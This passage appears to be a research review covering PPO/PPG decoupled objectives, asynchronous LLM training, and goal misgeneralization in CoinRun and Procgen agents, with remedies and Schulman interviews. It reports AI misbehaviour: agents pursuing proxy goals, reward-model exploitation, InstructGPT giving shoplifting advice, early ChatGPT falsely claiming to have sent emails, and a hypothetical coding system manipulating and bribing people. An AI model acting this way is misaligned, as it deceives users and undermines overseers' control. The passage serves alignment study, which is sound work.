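| Centre of mass, in updates | 8 | 32 |
| Decay rate | 0.889 | about 0.970 |
| Policy iterations per PPG phase | 32 | 128 |
| Iterations used for advantage statistics | default | 4 × default |

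Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Gradients from batches four times smaller are noisier and typically about twice as large, so Adam already makes each update half as large. Halving the step size as well gives the required factor of four. Each update now uses 2,048 timesteps instead of 8,192, so a centre of mass of 32 updates keeps the proximal policy's average age at 65,536 timesteps. Running 128 policy iterations keeps the amount of data in each PPG phase the same. PPO also rescales advantages using their mean and spread, and estimating these from more iterations keeps them reliable.

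The team tested PPG-EWMA with 256 parallel copies, then repeatedly cut the number by a factor of four, down to one. The average final normalized score differed by only 0.052 between the largest and smallest batches. Most of that came from Heist, where the difference was 0.55. Without Heist, the average difference was 0.019. The team tried further adjustments to Adam but could not explain the result on Heist.

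The team left out one adjustment at a time and found that some mattered far more than others. The difference between the largest and smallest batches grew by 0.709 without the change to Adam's step size and by 0.224 without the change to the advantage statistics. It grew by only 0.030 when the team removed the moving average altogether and used plain PPG. The moving average, the paper's main innovation, therefore contributed little to this result, perhaps because PPG is not very sensitive to how tightly the objective limits policy changes. The experiment did not include PPO-EWMA, since the adjustments assume one pass over each batch and PPO normally makes three.

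At the normal batch size, the moving average improved performance slightly but consistently. The team had tuned the decay rate on eight games, and the EWMA versions of both PPO and PPG beat the originals on all of the other eight. The moving average increased network computation by 30 per cent for PPO and 2.3 per cent for PPG.

### A revised explanation of PPO

Hilton and colleagues argue that PPO should keep the new policy close to some recent version so that it does not change too fast, but that this version need not be the behavior policy, the one that collected the data. They therefore consider the usual justification for PPO, that an update is trustworthy only if the new policy stays close to the behavior policy, subtly wrong. They suggest thinking of PPO as a natural policy gradient method, which seeks the most improvement relative to how much the policy changes.

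This view conflicts with Schulman's 2015 work on trust regions, which found it helpful to limit changes relative to the behavior policy. Hilton and colleagues suspect that this kind of limit was easier to tune at the time. In their stale-data test, however, staying close to the behavior policy made training more stable when the data was very old, so distance from that policy does seem to matter once it becomes large enough.

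### Asynchronous training of language models

Researchers have since used the decoupled objective to train language models, where each piece of text the model writes counts as an action. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, let some processors generate answers continuously while others update the model, so the training data often comes from older versions. They credit Hilton and colleagues for the objective but use the weights from just before each training step as the proximal policy, because a moving average would take too much computing power. With data up to four training steps old, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 42.2 per cent on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition with the decoupled objective and 23.3 per cent without it, though each figure comes from a single training run. Training without stale data gave 42.0 per cent. Li, Wu and Shen (2026), in *A-3PO*,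 also credit Hilton and colleagues, although they wrongly say the original tests used Atari games. They estimate the proximal policy from probabilities already available, which cut training time for an 8-billion-parameter model from 16.1 to 14.5 hours with similar results. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026), which credits the decoupled approach to AReaL, reports that A-3PO's training collapsed on a model of that size. Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, describes a related problem in ordinary PPO. If a program recomputes the old policy just before a single update, the ratio is always 1 and the clip never takes effect. To handle stale data, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, discard some of the stalest answers and compare the current policy directly with the one that generated the data. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COPC*, argue that old data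 also distorts the advantages. With those corrected too, their model averaged 50.3 per cent on five mathematics tests, against 48.3 per cent with AReaL's method.

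## Goal misgeneralization: agents that keep their skill and pursue the wrong goal

Agents in Sonic earn reward for moving right, while agents in CoinRun earn it only for collecting the coin. But the coin is always at the far right, so a CoinRun agent that just runs right earns as much. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun and then moved the coin. The agents still dodged monsters and jumped over pits, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

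In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays capable in a new setting but pursues a proxy instead of the intended goal. Langosco's team names two conditions for it. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in the new setting, and some proxy must correlate with reward in training but not in the new setting. Both are necessary but not sufficient, because an agent could still learn the intended goal. The team expects agents to favour a proxy that is easier to recognize than the intended goal or that gives more frequent feedback.

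Goal misgeneralization differs from simple overfitting, in which an agent loses its skill on new levels and dies or gets stuck. It also differs from exploiting a badly written reward, as the Sonic agent did when it scored well by slipping through the walls of a level, which nobody intended. The CoinRun agent scores badly under a reward that correctly describes what the designers wanted.

To define the failure formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions in an episode:

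p_agt(τ) = sum over R of p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = sum over d of p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d)

Here p_agt is the probability of the trajectory if it came from an agent pursuing a reward function R, and p_dev is its probability if it came from a "device" d, a fixed rule for reacting to observations without pursuing a goal. The weights η are the prior plausibility of each reward function or device. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and p_agt is higher than p_dev on average.

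The team checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. The calculation gave a probability of over 99.9 per cent that an agent had produced a path leading straight to the goal's former location, compared with 7 per cent for a path that wandered at random. But the team had constructed these paths to fit the descriptions, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments. In the Procgen games, the researchers had to infer the goal from the agents' behaviour.

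### Moving the coin

The team trained the CoinRun agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million timesteps, then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. They also trained agents on sets in which some levels had a randomly placed coin. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had one, agents missed the coin far less often in the test, and larger shares reduced the misses further.

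The share of coins an agent collects is hard to interpret by itself, because an agent running right will hit many of them by accident. In *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the moved coin on 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels, while a script that moved right with random jumps and ducks collected it on 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. On one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

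A fairer comparison is how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Langosco's agents collected the visible coin more often than that, even when every training level had the coin at the end, so the coin seems to have influenced them somewhat. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. Neither team explains why the results differ. In both experiments, the agent mostly ran to the end of the level.

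### Corners, colours and keys

In Procgen's Maze, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. Langosco's team trained agents with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When the team then placed the cheese at random, the agents still went to the corner. In some runs, the team scattered the cheese over a region around the corner during training, and the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

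In another maze experiment, agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere, so position was not a clue. They then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to it. The agents evidently relied more on colour than shape, though their training had favoured neither.

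The last game, adapted from Heist, has keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up a key, and only opened chests earn reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys an agent found limited its score. When the test reversed that ratio, the agents still went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of them. Some spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys that the game displays in the corner of the screen.

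### The policy and the value function learned different proxies

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues examined the policy and the value function separately. They compared the value function's output on 950 images from different parts of levels, with and without a coin. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

They then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent ran through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it got that far, even though the value function gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin had always been. A policy that followed those estimates would have stopped there. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the value function had learned to associate the wall with reward. If the two can differ like this, a policy could pursue a proxy even when its value function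 is correct.

### What a closed gap could not reveal

The high test scores in Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun experiment showed that the agents' skill carried over to new layouts. The scores could not show which goal the agents had learned, because the coin was always at the end of the level. The same is true of the higher scores achieved with techniques such as data augmentation and the L2 penalty.

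More levels of the same kind don't help either. Langosco's agents trained on 100,000 levels, and Shah and colleagues drew theirs from a pool of nearly 100 million. The coin was always at the end of these levels, and the agents still ran past it in the test. A small number of levels that separated the goal from the proxy did help. When Shah's team placed the coin at random within the rightmost fifth of each training level, the agent learned to collect it anywhere.

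### Is "goal" the right word?

The CoinRun agent arguably did nothing wrong, since two goals fitted its training equally well and it learned one of them. Likewise, choosing yellow gems over lines is a mistake only if the designers meant "lines". Langosco's team accepts that the training levels left the goal undetermined, so that the outcome depended on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and training algorithm to pick up some patterns before others.

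Training nearly always leaves some part of the goal undetermined, because many features of the world stay fixed during training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. The goal of booking restaurants and the goal of booking what the user prefers would have led to the same behavior until the pandemic made restaurants risky.

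Some of the failures also occurred when training did contain the relevant information. In a small game built by Shah's team, agents earn reward for apples, lose it when monsters catch them, and can pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone, even though they had never received reward for a shield in training. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved correctly.

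Shah's team uses "goal" only for a task that an agent's behaviour can be viewed as solving in a given setting. A separate objection is that the word reads too much into the behaviour of a game-playing network, but this definition does not assume that the network represents a goal internally or desires to reach it. Goals in this sense can still help predict behaviour. "Move right" and "go to the wall" describe the same behaviour on normal levels, but only an agent with the goal "move right" would be expected to run through a permeable wall. Because the policy and value function disagreed, though, it is hard to say that the whole agent had one goal.

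It is much less clear how often the problem arises without anyone arranging it. Shah's team acknowledges that researchers produced most of the examples deliberately. One example the team did not design involved an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following an expert bot. When the team replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too. It scored far worse than it would have by moving at random, even though its inputs included its past rewards, which showed that it was going wrong.

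### Finding the levels that matter

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied training in which levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy are rare. If the cheese is away from the corner in one training level in a thousand, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most a thousandth of the average reward available. Ordinary training maximizes that average, so it may never correct such a small loss. They prove that a policy that fully pursues the proxy can count as successfully trained if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the margin by which training falls short of the optimum.

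They propose training against regret, the reward an agent misses on a level compared with the best possible policy:

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

V(π, θ) is the total reward that policy π can expect on level θ. Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over mixes of levels. In practice, a second program, the adversary, keeps selecting levels on which the agent's regret is high. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary selects levels with the cheese away from the corner, and the mouse trains on them until it stops ignoring the cheese. A policy within a small margin of the minimax optimum is provably within the same margin of the best possible reward on every mix of levels the adversary could have chosen. This guarantee requires that the policy can observe the whole level, but a slightly weaker version holds when it cannot.

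The team tested this on three small grid games modelled on Langosco's. With ordinary training, agents learned the right goal only when enough levels distinguished it from the proxy. The share needed was about 10 per cent in the corner maze and in keys and chests, and about 1 per cent in a maze where the cheese usually sat on a dish. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 per cent, and some succeeded at lower shares.

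The results depended on how accurately the adversary estimated regret, which requires knowing the best achievable reward on a level. When the team calculated that reward exactly, the strongest adversary, which also edits levels to make new ones, worked at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. When the team used the agent's best past score instead, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. The agent rarely got high scores by chance on levels with few chests, so this method underestimated its regret there.

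The adversary could select levels that separated the goal from the proxy only if such levels were already in the training set or its edits could create them. The method also needs a correct reward on those unusual levels, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also repeat a warning from Ngo and colleagues that making skills more robust without correcting the goal could make the outcome worse, because a more capable agent pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

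Armstrong's team instead asked a person to choose the agent's goal. The agent explored 50 levels with the coin moved, without receiving any reward, and formed two hypotheses about what the reward had been for. The person chose between two pictures, one for each hypothesis. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent collected the coin on 71.70 per cent of levels, compared with 65.42 per cent for an agent that pursued both hypotheses at once without human help. The paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", overstates this result, since the agent still missed the coin on more than a quarter of levels. The algorithm belongs to the team's company, Aligned AI, and the team gives few details of how it works.

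### Language models, and what Schulman said later

Something similar can happen in language models without any RL. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of arithmetic dialogues. In each, the computer asked for the values of two unknown variables before giving the answer. The model handled problems with one or three unknowns, but when there were none it still output a question first, such as "What's 6?"

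They also discuss a possible case in InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with RL from human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions, where being informative was always right. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded such advice. In that case the reward was wrong, and the example is not goal misgeneralization. Schulman co-authored the InstructGPT paper, working mainly on the RL infrastructure and training details.

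Schulman discussed that work on the podcast TalkRL in 2022. He said language models "generalize surprisingly well", at least by the standards of people who remembered when researchers trained everything from scratch and the results were fragile. For example, InstructGPT could often follow instructions in languages that its instruction training had not included. Schulman credited this to its earlier training on very diverse internet text, which the Procgen agents never had.

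Schulman was more worried about the reward model, a network that learns from human ratings to score a language model's answers. A policy trained against it will exploit its errors. Schulman considered this worse than ordinary failures on unfamiliar inputs because training pushes the policy toward those errors. The reward itself is faulty in this case, whereas in goal misgeneralization the agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward.

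Schulman's description of alignment is closer to the CoinRun problem. He describes it as mostly about "getting the model to try to do the right thing", as distinct from what the model can do. He also agreed with the computer scientist Stuart Russell that powerful agents should remain uncertain about what people want. Shah's team lists a related remedy, in which the system keeps every hypothesis that fits the training data and asks a human when those hypotheses conflict. They warn that such a system could be too cautious to be useful.

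In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman said that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or ordered a car. About 30 training examples in which the model explained that it lacked such an ability were enough to correct this, he said, even for abilities the examples did not mention. As with the 2 per cent of CoinRun levels, a small amount of well-chosen data had a large effect. But ChatGPT already had a broad knowledge of language, and Schulman was speaking from memory, not reporting a controlled test.

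Schulman told Patel that models have "drives and goals in some meaningful way", but training on human feedback felt very safe to him because the model was only trying to produce text that people would approve of. Shah's team had described how a goal like that might go wrong. In their hypothetical story, which they call quite implausible as written, a coding system learns to get people to click the "merge" button rather than write good code, and ends up stealing money to bribe them. Schulman saw little reason why a model writing an app would seek power, but accepted that an open-ended task such as "make money" might lead to harmful behaviour.

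When Patel asked how a company could know that a much more capable system was safe to release, Schulman suggested testing it in simulated deployments designed to be "much more likely to fail" than real use. The CoinRun equivalent would be a test with the coin moved, though Schulman did not mention Procgen or goal misgeneralization in either interview.
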